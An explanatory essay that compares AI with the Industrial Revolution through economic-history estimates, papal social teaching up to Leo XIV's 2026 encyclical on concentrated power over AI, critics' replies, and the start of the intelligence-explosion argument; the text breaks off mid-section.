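# AI, the concentration of power, and the comparison with industrialisation

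## What would make AI a turning point like industrialisation

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people used to think needed a human mind, such as translating, programming or planning an experiment. Writers on AI often compare it with the Industrial Revolution, the move from hand production to machine production that began in eighteenth-century Britain. Pope Leo XIV made the comparison in May 2026 and also warned that power over AI is gathering in few hands. Those who make the comparison are claiming that AI is a turning point, a change that sets the level of wealth, the distribution of power, or both on a lastingly different course.

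Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, argues that the concentrated ownership of factories, rather than the factories themselves, destabilised nineteenth-century society. On this account, the corresponding danger with AI lies in control over data, platforms and compute (the computing power needed to train and run AI systems). Whoever has that control can decide which work to automate first and who may use the strongest systems. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, observes that societies are leaving the choice of AI's path largely to corporations, which have limited concern for the wider economy. Power could therefore become more concentrated, with fewer people, firms or states holding a growing share of the ability to decide economic, political or military outcomes, even if AI made everybody richer.

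### The Industrial Revolution and its successors

Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution in Britain from about 1760 to 1830. CORE Econ's *Prosperity, inequality, and planetary limits* quotes the economic historian David Landes, who called it "an interrelated succession of technological changes" that transformed the societies where they took place. The famous ones were machines for spinning cotton, new ways of making iron with coal, and James Watt's improved steam engine of 1769.

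These inventions depended on a change in energy sources. Earlier economies got most of their heat from wood and much of their pulling power from animals, so they needed land for forests and fodder. Coal and steam reduced that need, and *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) treats the falling importance of land as a main reason output grew faster. Steam engines spread slowly. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) puts British steam power at about 35,000 horsepower in 1800, 160,000 in 1830, 1.7 million in 1870 and 9.65 million in 1907.

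Industrialisation also moved spinning and weaving from family homes and small workshops into factories, where an owner set the hours and the pace. Kishtainy writes that many weavers who stayed at their hand looms in mid-nineteenth-century Manchester survived on collapsing wages and 18-hour days. According to the Economics Observatory, the lowest-paid workers had no property, no vote and no predictable employment, and wages lagged far behind output per worker for decades, a period that economists call Engels' pause. The long-run gains were still enormous. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, the vast majority of people lived in extreme poverty in the early nineteenth century, compared with less than 10 per cent today.

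The usual count, which Kishtainy follows, has three industrial revolutions, driven by steam, electricity (from the late nineteenth century) and information and communications technology (from the late twentieth). The second generally also includes the internal combustion engine and the chemical industry. "Fourth industrial revolution" is a looser label for AI and other recent technologies, and it can mislead. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that people who use the phrase typically mean something far smaller than the first industrial revolution, next to which the second and third hardly stand out on a chart of recorded history.

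### General-purpose technology and transformative AI

Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies. Such a technology meets three criteria: most of the economy comes to use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. Crafts uses a definition of this kind. The third criterion separates a general-purpose technology from an ordinary good invention. A better loom makes cheaper cloth, but a cheaper source of power gives people a reason to redesign looms, mills, mines and ships. Kishtainy thinks AI is probably a general-purpose technology, partly because it may be a new method of inventing.

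Knowing that a technology belongs to this class does little to help predict when its benefits will arrive. A new technology is at first such a small part of the economy that even rapid improvement in it barely affects the economy as a whole. Steam is an extreme example. Crafts estimates that it added less than 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1830, and 0.24 points a year between 1830 and 1860, most of that through railways. His figure for electricity in the United States between 1899 and 1929 is 0.54 points. For a long time, water power was cheaper than steam for most users. According to an older calculation that Crafts cites, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower if Watt had never improved the steam engine.

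"Transformative AI" sets a much higher bar. The term comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post explaining the priorities of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In its rough form the definition covers any AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

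- It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It could itself be the driver, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects, so a system could qualify without being conscious or matching people in every ability. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records that some other scholars adopted the term for that reason. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of reaching transformative AI by 2036 at 10 per cent or more.

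The three routes differ more than they appear to. An AI that takes over half the world's paid work would show up in output statistics, whereas one that lets a government watch everyone at little cost could change who rules and how, even though it might not affect those statistics. The phrase "as big as the Industrial Revolution" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies the kind of change.

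### Size, power and permanence

People often conflate three tests when they discuss turning points, though a technology can pass one and fail another. The first is how much the economy changes. The second is whether different people, firms or states end up in control. The third is whether the changes last or the old course returns.

The Green Revolution, the twentieth-century spread of high-yielding crops and new farming methods, had large effects but did little to change who held power. Muehlhauser reports in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* that some people credit it with saving over a billion lives from starvation and turning India from a country in famine into an exporter of wheat. It favoured some farmers over others, but it did not put a new class or a new kind of state in charge of India.

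From 1945, by contrast, nuclear weapons gave a few states a destructive capacity that no army could counter, and the ranking of world powers has reflected this ever since. But the weapons added almost nothing to anyone's income. Makrehchi notes that daily life for most people went on under a system of deterrence and treaties.

British industry is the best example of why lasting wealth and lasting power need to be considered separately. Steam power and factories made the world permanently richer, but Britain's dominance in them faded. Its economy was the most productive in the world in the mid-nineteenth century, but US growth overtook Britain's after 1870, according to the Economics Observatory. Anyone who says that AI will have permanent effects therefore needs to specify whether they mean that the wealth will last or that the same people will keep control of it.

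Gains in living standards can be lost. The clearest example is England after the Black Death, where the gain came from a plague rather than an invention. England lost about half its population between 1300 and 1450, which made labour scarce and raised wages substantially. By 1630 the population had recovered, and both wages and population were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels in the data that Bouscasse and colleagues use. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, look at output per person instead of wages and find that England stayed about 40 per cent richer after the Black Death than before it. Whether a gain counts as permanent can therefore depend on whether it is measured by output per person or by workers' wages.

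### How abrupt was industrialisation?

To judge whether AI's effects could match those of industrialisation, it helps to know how fast industrialisation was. In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output accelerated sharply around 1800, consistent with the economist Walt Rostow's idea of a "take-off" into growth within a generation or so. But in *British Industrialization Before 1841* (1982), Harley built new indices of industrial production and found growth about a third slower than the accepted figures. Slower growth towards a known endpoint implies a higher starting point, so Harley estimated that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century had been nearly twice as high as people assumed. Nicholas Crafts reached similar conclusions for the economy as a whole, and the revision became known as the Crafts–Harley view.

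The method behind many of these figures is growth accounting. It splits the growth of output Y into a part due to more capital K, a part due to more labour L, and a remainder A:

ΔY/Y = αΔK/K + (1 − α)ΔL/L + ΔA/A

Here α is capital's share of income. The remainder, total factor productivity, is the growth that extra machines and workers cannot account for, and economists often treat it as a rough measure of technical progress. Crafts presents his results alongside those of Charles Feinstein, who used the older output data. All figures are percentages per year.

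| Estimate | Period | Output growth | From capital | From labour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 1761–1800 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Feinstein | 1801–1830 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Feinstein | 1831–1860 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Crafts | 1760–1780 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.0 |
| Crafts | 1780–1831 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| Crafts | 1831–1873 | 2.4 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

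The periods do not match exactly, but the revised estimates mostly remove the burst of productivity growth that Feinstein found after 1800. In the revised account, Britain grew largely by adding workers and equipment, and productivity picked up only later. Using newer data, Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, lowers the estimate of total factor productivity growth for 1801–1830 further, to 0.19 per cent a year, and describes a slow acceleration. He argues that the acceleration was slow because dramatic technical progress affected only a relatively small part of the economy.

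Growth per person was slower still, since the population was rising fast. Crafts and Mills fit a trend with breaks to six centuries of output data. They estimate growth of 0.03 per cent a year before 1663, 0.84 per cent until 1707, 0.27 per cent until 1822 and 1.03 per cent afterwards. Income takes more than 250 years to double at 0.27 per cent a year, and under 70 at 1.03 per cent. Growth did accelerate, but only towards the end of the classic Industrial Revolution, and it had also accelerated about 150 years earlier.

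How sharp the break looks also depends on the model. Bouscasse and colleagues infer productivity from wages and population. They find no productivity growth before 1600, then growth of about 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. An earlier version of their paper estimated 4 per cent a decade, followed by a jump to 18 per cent. The later version allows for land becoming less important as steam spread, and without that allowance the break around 1810 is much larger. But an economy that escapes the limits of land has surely changed fundamentally, whether or not the change is counted as productivity growth.

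Crafts still sees something revolutionary in Britain's industrialisation. In earlier centuries, population growth as fast as Britain's would have reduced output per worker. Instead, output per worker rose by 0.78 per cent a year between 1780 and 1860, and Crafts attributes 0.68 percentage points of that to technological change. This growth was modest, but it had a large effect because it could continue.

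### Measuring the break

The change continued, and over two centuries it became far larger than any before it. In 2017 the researcher Luke Muehlhauser tried to quantify the difference using six measures for which scholars have estimates reaching back to about 1000 BCE: life expectancy, output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity, and the share of people living in a democracy. For each, he compared the ups and downs before industrialisation with the gap between the pre-industrial and post-industrial eras.

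Muehlhauser estimates that average life expectancy worldwide changed by perhaps 5 years in all the centuries before industrialisation and by about 36 years during it. The economic historian Brad DeLong estimates that world output per person, adjusted for prices, stayed between 90 and 200 dollars until 1800, then reached 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. Muehlhauser concludes that no other transition in recorded history, good or bad, was nearly as large.

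The exercise has weaknesses, several of which he points out. For some measures, the pre-industrial record is little more than a gently sloping line through historians' guesses. The energy and military series cover only the leading regions of East and West. He takes the Industrial Revolution to be the main cause of the change, while granting that this is "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove". The income figures support his caution, since more than nine-tenths of the rise came after 1900, in the age of electricity, engines and eventually computers. Anyone who concludes from the chart that the later industrial revolutions were trivial is in effect crediting their gains to the first.

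There is also a dispute about what the flat line before 1800 means. DeLong quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who objects that technology kept improving, but the gains went into feeding a growing population, so income per person stayed flat. Data on total output give this some support. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plots the size of the world economy against the time it took to double and finds the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend, though it calls the analysis very crude. On that reading, the world economy had been speeding up for millennia.

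Muehlhauser's six measures mostly cover the size of a change and, to some degree, its permanence, but they reveal much less about power. War-making capacity measures how much force the leading societies could use, not who within them controlled that force, and he found no long-run averages for inequality within countries. Only the spread of democracy concerns who governs. A case for AI as a turning point in wealth can draw on this record, but a case about power needs a different kind of evidence.

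Views on AI today fall into three main camps. Pope Leo XIV sees AI as a change like the Industrial Revolution, and sees a danger that its power will be concentrated in a few hands. Others expect a far larger change, in which AI takes over research and most paid work. This might happen through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Still others expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, as fast as firms and public bodies can reorganise their work around it.

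## Papal teaching on power and labour, from factories to AI

When Leo XIV compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, he draws on a series of papal letters, or encyclicals, that began in 1891. The Catholic Church calls the teaching in them its social doctrine. The first letter in the series dealt with the social question, the nineteenth-century name for the poverty, insecurity and conflict that industrial wage labour brought. Leo XIV thinks AI raises that question again, and he judges AI companies by principles that earlier popes worked out for mill owners and bankers. His comparison depends on how well those principles fit the new case, so it helps to know what the earlier popes argued and assumed.

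### The argument of *Rerum Novarum*

In *Rerum Novarum* (May 1891), Leo XIII traces the misery of industrial workers to a loss of protection. Governments had abolished the old guilds in the previous century and nothing had replaced them, so each worker faced his employer alone. Meanwhile, hiring and trade had come into the hands of comparatively few people, who had laid on the poor "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself". Later in the letter, he explains that their wealth gives them the power to control labour and trade, manipulate the sources of supply for their own benefit, and influence government.

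The socialists of the day wanted to end this by transferring private property to the state or to municipal bodies. Leo XIII thinks workers would be the first to suffer. He argues that a man works to get something of his own, and if he saves part of his pay and buys land, the land is his wages in another form. A state that abolishes ownership therefore takes away his freedom to dispose of what he earned. Leo also argues that humans, unlike animals, can plan ahead for needs that keep coming back, so they have a natural right to own things permanently, including the soil that will feed them next year. Someone who clears and farms wild land makes his labour part of it, and it would be unjust for anyone else to enjoy the result. In Leo's view, the family is older than the state, and a father can provide for his children's future only if he has productive property to leave them. He also expects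 that under common ownership nobody would have a reason to exert his talents, and everyone would end up equally poor.

The argument about savings is a good defence of a worker's small plot, but it does not easily extend to a mill owner's fortune. The one about labour might even count against the mill owner, since other people did the spinning. Leo XIII does set some limits on owners. He writes that God gave the earth to mankind in general and left its division to human industry and law. Following Thomas Aquinas, he separates the right to own something from the right to use it however one likes, and he tells owners who have met their own needs to give to the poor from what remains. Except in extreme cases, though, he treats this as a duty of charity, which human law does not enforce.

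Leo XIII rejects the view, held by defenders of the free labour market, that a wage is fair whenever both sides have agreed to it. He argues that labour is both personal and necessary. A worker's strength belongs to him, and on that ground alone he could sell it for any price or give it away. But people also have a duty to stay alive, and the poor can do so only by working. A man who has to eat cannot really refuse an offer, so his consent does not prove the wage fair. Leo XIII therefore holds that a wage must be at least enough to support "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner", and that a worker who accepts less for fear of something worse is a victim of force. He would rather have associations or boards settle pay and hours, with the state called on only if needed.

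The just wage is also his answer to concentrated wealth. A worker whose pay comfortably supports a family can save and become an owner. The law should therefore "induce as many as possible of the people to become owners". He expects this to narrow the gulf between the two classes without confiscation, provided that taxes do not exhaust people's savings.

Leo XIII says the state should in principle treat all classes alike, but should take special care of wage-earners because their labour makes states rich and they have fewer means of protecting themselves than the wealthy do. The authorities should step in when nothing else can prevent a harm, such as excessive hours, degrading conditions, or work unsuited to a person's age or sex. He wants shorter hours for miners, rest on Sundays, and no factory work for children until their bodies and minds are ready. He also wants governments to protect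 property, restrain agitators and remove the causes of strikes before they break out. In each case, the law should go no further than is needed to remedy the harm.

He devotes eleven paragraphs to workers' associations, almost as many as to property. He argues that people have a natural right to form them, and that a state that banned them would contradict the principle of its own existence, since both arise from the human tendency to live in society. He wants associations to settle disputes through committees, try to keep their members in work, and maintain a fund for accidents, sickness and old age. Some might include employers. He suspects that secret leaders hostile to Christianity run many of the existing unions, and he urges Catholics to found their own.

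Leo XIII did not want these bodies to wage class war. He writes that rich and poor need each other, since "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital". He also thought that no remedy would work without a return to Christian morals, so reading the letter as a programme of labour law leaves out what he considered the main part. Fortune (2026) credits the letter with helping to reshape economic policy around workers' rights.

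### Economic power in 1931

Forty years later, during the Depression, the main threat seemed to come from finance. *Quadragesimo Anno* (Pius XI, 1931) describes an "economic dictatorship" of a few people who often do not own the wealth they control, but direct invested funds and manage other people's money as they please. The strongest among them control credit, which Pius compares to the life-blood of the economy, so that "no one can breathe against their will".

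Pius XI blames the concentration of economic power on unlimited competition, which destroys itself because only the strongest survive. The survivors struggle for economic supremacy, and then for control of the state, so that they can use its resources and authority in their economic struggles. The state, which should stand above private interests, becomes a slave to them. States in turn use their economic strength against one another.

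Pius XI's remedies go further than Leo XIII's. He wants public authority to keep both competition and economic dictatorship within limits, and workers to share in ownership, management or profits where possible. He accepts that the state should reserve certain kinds of property for itself, because they carry too much power to leave safely in private hands. He still rejects socialism, and says that nobody can be both a good Catholic and a true socialist.

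A state with so much to do is in danger of taking over everything else. Pius XI thought this was already happening. He argued that individualism had destroyed the guilds and associations that once stood between the person and the state, and that the state had taken on their burdens and was overwhelmed by them. He answered with subsidiarity, the principle that higher authorities should support smaller communities and not take over what these can do themselves. He called taking over such work an injustice and a disturbance of right order. He thought a government that respected this rule would have more strength for the work that only it can do, which he listed as "directing, watching, urging, restraining".

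The principle can be hard to apply, because an organisation can have the form of an intermediate association but in practice be an arm of the government. Pius XI's own letter illustrates the difficulty. He hoped that new bodies uniting the employers and workers of each industry would fill the gap the guilds had left. He then described, without naming the country, the system that Fascist Italy had recently set up, in which the state licensed the official syndicates and banned strikes. He saw advantages in it, including peace between the classes and the repression of socialist organisations, but he also reported the fear that the state was "substituting itself for free activity".

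### Leo XIV on private power

Two days after his election, Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because Leo XIII had "addressed the social question in the context of the first great industrial revolution" (*Meeting with the College of Cardinals*, 2025). He said the Church now offers its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to AI. By the usual count, though, Leo XIII was writing during the second industrial revolution.

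Pope Leo XIV made the full case on 25 May 2026 in an encyclical that runs to 42,000 words, according to The New Republic's *Pope Leo XIV Takes on the Silicon Valley Oligarchy*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) reports that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was at the Vatican presentation. The theologian Anna Rowlands (2026), who spoke at the launch, linked the letter to Pope Francis's warning, eleven years earlier, about a "technocratic paradigm" that measures human worth by utility.

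Leo XIV's main claim about power, in paragraph 5 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, is that it was once largely up to the state to guide innovation, but the main drivers today are private and often transnational companies with more resources and capacity to intervene than many governments. He gives no figures for this comparison. Because of this shift, he writes, technological power has taken on an "unprecedented" private aspect, which makes it harder to direct towards the common good. In paragraph 95 he says these companies control platforms, infrastructure, data and computing power, which lets them set the terms on which other people get access and decide what becomes visible. When only a few hold this power, he adds, it tends to become opaque and to escape public oversight.

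In paragraph 6, Leo XIV describes the present as a "change of era" in which some people compete over the new technologies, others reflect on them, and most watch from a distance and hope for the best. He contrasts two building projects from the Bible. The builders of the Tower of Babel had a single language, technology and direction, while Nehemiah rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family its own section. These images explain why Leo XIV would object to a few companies designing AI for everybody, even if the product were good.

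Leo XIV applies this to alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In paragraph 107 of his letter, he writes that making AI more moral will not suffice when only a handful of people decide what counts as moral, because their vision would become the "invisible infrastructure" of the systems everyone else uses. He wants people to be able to debate the ethical frameworks openly and test them against shared standards of justice. A company could meet every technical goal of alignment without answering his objection, which is about who chooses the values. An essay in Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, similarly argues that anyone who treats the letter as advice on the moral use of AI misses its concern with who takes part in design.

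The encyclical's best-known phrase is Leo XIV's call for "disarming" AI (paragraph 110). He means freeing it from the race for stronger algorithms and larger datasets, in which companies seek commercial dominance and states seek geopolitical dominance. He also means rejecting the idea that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". He adds that this does not mean rejecting AI, and that regulation alone will not be enough. Writing in Commonweal (2026), John Slattery, who directs a centre for ethics in science and technology at Duquesne University, takes the phrase to mean that AI should serve communities instead of wealth and power.

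Disarmament is hard to define as a policy for AI. Under arms treaties, inspectors count warheads, but Leo XIV does not say what they would count for AI. He also asks for AI to become more accessible, which could make the race harder to slow, since wider access gives more firms and governments the means to compete.

### Algorithms as common goods, firms as the highest authority

In the encyclical, Leo XIV adapts two older principles to the new economy. One is the universal destination of goods, which holds that the world's goods are for everyone, so private property carries duties to others. Earlier popes had applied it mainly to land and natural resources. In paragraph 67 he extends it to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. Wealth increasingly depends on these, he argues, so a few owners who keep them to themselves shut other people out of the economy.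 He objects to concentration "without adequate forms of sharing and access", so he does not demand public ownership. He goes furthest on data. Because many people contribute to it, he says in paragraph 108 that its ownership cannot stay solely in private hands, and he asks for creative ways of managing it as a common good.

Papal teaching on property has shifted since 1891. Leo XIII wanted the law to treat private ownership as "sacred and inviolable", while Leo XIV quotes a later text saying that the Christian tradition never recognised property rights as "absolute or inviolable". The two popes had different opponents, and Leo XIII allowed the state to control the use of property for the public good. But he put ownership first and left most sharing to charity, whereas Leo XIV puts first the universal destination of goods, the principle that the earth's goods are meant for everyone, and makes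 ownership serve it. John Pinheiro of the Acton Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, noticed the change at once, writing in *Freedom and Responsibility* (2026) that this principle now ranks with the four that the Church's official compendium treats as fundamental: human dignity, the common good, subsidiarity and solidarity.

Leo XIII's argument from labour is awkward to apply to AI models. He thought that a farmer who improves a field leaves his mark on it and deserves the result. An AI company can make that claim for its engineers, but so can the people whose writing and pictures it used as training data. Slattery complains in Commonweal that Leo XIV's encyclical says nothing about artists whose work went into these systems without payment or credit. Its remark that data has many contributors would support them, but Leo XIV does not follow it up. A company can also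 let others copy a model and still have it, which a farmer cannot do with a field. Scarcity is therefore a weak reason for keeping people from using a model, though it remains a fair one for limiting access to the chips and electricity that a model needs.

The other change concerns subsidiarity, which popes had mostly used to restrain the state. Leo XIV writes in paragraph 71 that the highest level in the digital economy is the major economic and technological actors, which have "de facto power over the conditions of everyday life". He says they must not impose their decisions from above, and asks for independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and ways to seek redress. In paragraph 72 he makes states and international bodies responsible for setting fair rules, so that schools, universities, local communities and associations have a say in decisions that affect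 them. A school that used an AI tutor, for example, would be entitled to know how the tutor's maker had decided what pupils may see, and to contest that decision.

The wording of 1931 leaves room for this, since Pius XI wrote of any "greater and higher association" and not only of governments. But his principle fits companies imperfectly. He held that a higher authority should not absorb the communities below it because it exists to help them. A company exists to serve its customers and owners, and it is not obvious that it owes a school any help in running the school's affairs. Leo XIV seems to assume that power on this scale brings a duty to help. Many people will agree, but this is a new premise, and he does not argue for it separately.

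### How closely AI resembles the factory age

Leo XIII wrote that "the events of one century are wonderfully like those of another" because providence directs them both. Leo XIV's comparison of AI with industrialisation fits well in some places and only loosely in others.

*Rerum Novarum* appeared about a century after factories began to spread in Britain, though the delay was shorter for many of Leo XIII's readers because industry reached much of Catholic Europe later. Commonweal praises *Magnifica Humanitas*, by contrast, for addressing a technology "as it takes hold instead of decades after". Early advice can do more good, because companies and laws are easier to shape before they settle, but it has less evidence to draw on. Leo XIII could observe strikes, wages and functioning unions, and most of his remedies already existed somewhere. Leo XIV concedes in paragraph 98 that any statement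 about AI may soon be out of date, and on mass unemployment he speaks only of a "legitimate fear" in some contexts.

"Unprecedented" is the weakest word in paragraph 5, because private owners also led the first industrialisation. Both earlier popes wrote about private power. Leo XIII described a wealthy party that controlled labour, trade and supplies, and Pius XI described financiers who were trying to capture the state. Leo XIV knows this, since he recounts Pius XI's 1931 warning about concentrated economic power in paragraph 31. His contrast works much better against the twentieth century, when governments built nuclear weapons and paid for much of the most advanced research. The narrower claim that private owners now hold a new kind of power might survive. No mill owner could decide what millions of people in other countries would read each morning, but a company that runs a large platform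 can influence it.

Leo XIV writes in paragraph 108 that AI strengthens those who already have money, expertise and data, "as with every major technological shift". In paragraph 17, however, he writes that AI "challenges the categories of Social Doctrine from within", which suggests a break with the past. The two claims are consistent, because a technology might distribute power in a familiar way while doing things that the old concepts do not cover. But the historical claim in paragraph 108 is doubtful. Industrialisation made new people powerful as well as strengthening those who already had power in 1760, many of whom were landowners. If AI only reinforced existing advantages, power would become more concentrated but stay with the same people. Yet in paragraph 5 Leo describes power moving from governments to companies.

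The claim in paragraph 17 is easier to defend because the encyclical supports it. Leo XIV had to extend the idea of property to cover algorithms and the idea of a higher authority to cover companies, but he changed the idea of work much less.

### Disputes over the remedy

Many critics accept the moral concern but reject the proposed remedies. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, gives the fullest free-market reply in *Markets, AI, and Human Flourishing* (Abbott, 2026). He argues that Leo XIV confuses moral ends with economic means. Catholic teaching can establish that workers matter, he says, but not that a particular labour law will help them. A wage floor or a compulsory benefit may protect people who already have jobs while discouraging firms from hiring the young, the disabled and the inexperienced.

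Leo XIV gives part of an answer in paragraph 24, where he says that social doctrine offers principles for judging events, not technical solutions. But he also proposes some policies. In paragraph 156 he wants every introduction of AI to come with verifiable measures to protect workers' jobs, and in paragraph 164 he calls for taxation, social protection and industrial policy to correct concentrations of wealth. Abbott can fairly ask whether these policies work.

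Abbott also thinks the encyclical gives too much weight to the visible losses from automation. People see the machine that replaces a worker but tend to overlook the lower prices, new businesses and higher wages that follow, because these arrive slowly and are spread across the economy. AI might bring cheap tutoring, translation and legal information to people who could never pay for a professional. Leo XIV argues in paragraph 158 that societies should make growth inclusive from the outset instead of waiting for it to reach the poor "eventually". British history partly supports both views. Industrialisation did make workers much richer in the end, but Engels' pause lasted so long that a worker could easily have died before wages caught up.

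Abbott's most damaging objection is that complicated rules for AI could protect the firms that worry the pope, because large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and lobbyists, while start-ups, universities and churches often cannot. The encyclical contains no developed answer. In paragraph 71 Leo XIV asks for fair access to data, which would help new competitors, and in paragraph 109 he lists "regulatory influence" among the things that a few now hold. But he never considers that his own proposals might add to that influence.

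Abbott traces this to a neglect of government failure. He draws on public choice economics, which studies politicians and officials as people with interests of their own, and he thinks Leo XIV treats the state as a neutral guardian. This is unfair to the tradition as a whole. In 1931 Pius XI described private interests capturing the state in a way that a public choice economist could accept, though he drew the opposite conclusion and called for public authority to bring economic power under control. No pope in this series of letters fully explains how a captured state could discipline the interests that captured it. Leo XIV comes closest by sharing oversight among states, international bodies and local associations, so that a company would have to capture all of them, but the associations have much less power than the state.

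An essay from the Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, presents the most extreme form of the objection. According to the essay, subsidiarity is the only coherent response to concentrated power, and nobody, including legislators, should write the rules for everyone else. Paragraph 71 contains a good reply. Platforms already write rules for their users, and those rules would stay in force if legislators withdrew.

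Critics on the left complain that Leo XIV asks for too little. Cusack (2026), in *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age*, reports that the New York Times found the encyclical "disappointingly mild", though The New Republic thought it was blunt. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* credits Leo XIII with giving the modern labour movement its moral backing and argues that Leo XIV has not matched him. The American socialist magazine Jacobin makes the sharpest criticism in *The Human Soul of the Fight to Control AI* (2026), which argues that Leo XIV identifies structural injustices clearly but is vague about the organised forces that could confront them. Pope Francis, by contrast, had actively supported unions and popular movements. The essay also sees it as a weakness that technologists have hardly attacked the encyclical's politics, reasoning that an effective challenge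 would have drawn more opposition.

The two popes' treatment of unions supports Jacobin's point about organisation. Leo XIII defended the right to form unions and discussed what they should do and how to run them. Leo XIV deals with today's unions mainly in paragraph 155, where he says that unions, cooperatives and welfare organisations improved labour law but are "no longer sufficient by themselves". He asks unions to represent people in new kinds of employment, and he calls for cooperation among politicians, labour organisations, businesses and scientists. Paragraph 72 adds schools, universities and religious institutions to those who should have a voice. A union can call a strike, but he does not say what a school could do if an AI company ignored it. The theologian Carmody Grey, whom Jacobin quotes, values the encyclical for its "style or approach" rather than for any proposal, which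 is a fair defence of a moral letter but concedes the point about organisation.

### Work when capital may not need labour

Leo XIV stays closest to the earlier popes when he writes about work. He argues in paragraphs 148 and 149 that work is more than a source of income, because people develop and express their dignity through it. Financial help may be necessary in emergencies, he writes, but it cannot be the only response to poverty. He doubts that AI is improving jobs as its promoters promise, and says it can strip workers of skills, place them under automated surveillance and force them to keep pace with machines. He adds that in many sectors a specialised minority already earns outsized pay while wages fall for a large part of the workforce.

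Leo XIV does not object to machines that take over exhausting or dangerous tasks. In paragraph 152 he nevertheless makes protecting employment the general rule, and says that higher profits cannot justify systematically sacrificing jobs. The effects will differ between places, since rich societies automate quickly while other regions remain stuck with underpaid labour and partial technology. In his view, even a rich society that employed only a small fraction of its people would harm the rest by leaving them inactive and without responsibility. In paragraph 156 he also asks for retraining open to everyone, and for companies to count the quality of work among their measures of success.

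This teaching depends on employers needing workers, which Leo XIII could take for granted. "Capital cannot do without labor" was true in 1891, and it gave employers a selfish reason to come to terms with their workers. If AI could do most paid work, capital could do without most people's labour. Leo XIII also based his argument for a just wage on the fact that the poor can live only by what they earn. In an economy with few jobs, they would still have a right to what they need to live, but a just wage would no longer secure it for them. His reasoning might then support a right to an income instead of a right to a decent job. Leo XIV moves slightly in that direction in paragraph 153, where he mentions progressive redistribution and "new rights of access to essential goods", but he keeps employment as the goal.

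An essay from the Acton Institute argues that AI's ability to replace human work is "profoundly limited" because it lacks wisdom and empathy. The essay bases this on Leo XIV's statement in paragraph 99 that AI systems do not understand what they produce. The inference is weak, because an employer who needs a translation or a computer program pays for the result, whether or not the system that produced it understood it. Leo XIV himself fears for jobs even though he denies that AI understands.

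Catholic Stand's *Magnifica Humanitas*, an essay on a Catholic website, starts from the opposite expectation. It objects that Leo XIV defends jobs that the technology may be making obsolete, when he needed an account of work that would survive the end of paid labour, centred on vocation, care, stewardship and worship. The encyclical contains some material for such an account. In paragraph 148 Leo XIV praises Saint Benedict, whose monks did not work for wages, for uniting prayer with daily work. In paragraph 154 he says that where work is shrinking or changing radically, people must rethink its nature and its connection to citizenship, so that those without jobs can still take part in society, but he does not say what they should conclude.

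## The case that AI will be a larger break than industrialisation

Leo XIII could assume that capital needs labour. Some philosophers, economists and AI researchers expect this to stop being true within a few decades, and they think the comparison with the Industrial Revolution understates what would follow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. MacAskill, a philosopher, had earlier doubted that the present is an exceptional moment in history.

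To convey the speed of change that AI could bring, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. The first non-stop flight across the Pacific is in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would not think any faster, and many institutions would keep to their old schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second comparison, in which the century takes its usual time but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

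They treat total factor productivity growth of 1.25 per cent a year as normal progress. Fitting a century of that progress into a decade would mean growth of about 13 per cent a year. Crafts's latest estimate for Britain between 1801 and 1830 is 0.19 per cent a year.

### How fast AI research effort grows

The argument starts from the supply of researchers. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's contribution as "AI research effort", the number of human researchers who could contribute the same amount working remotely.

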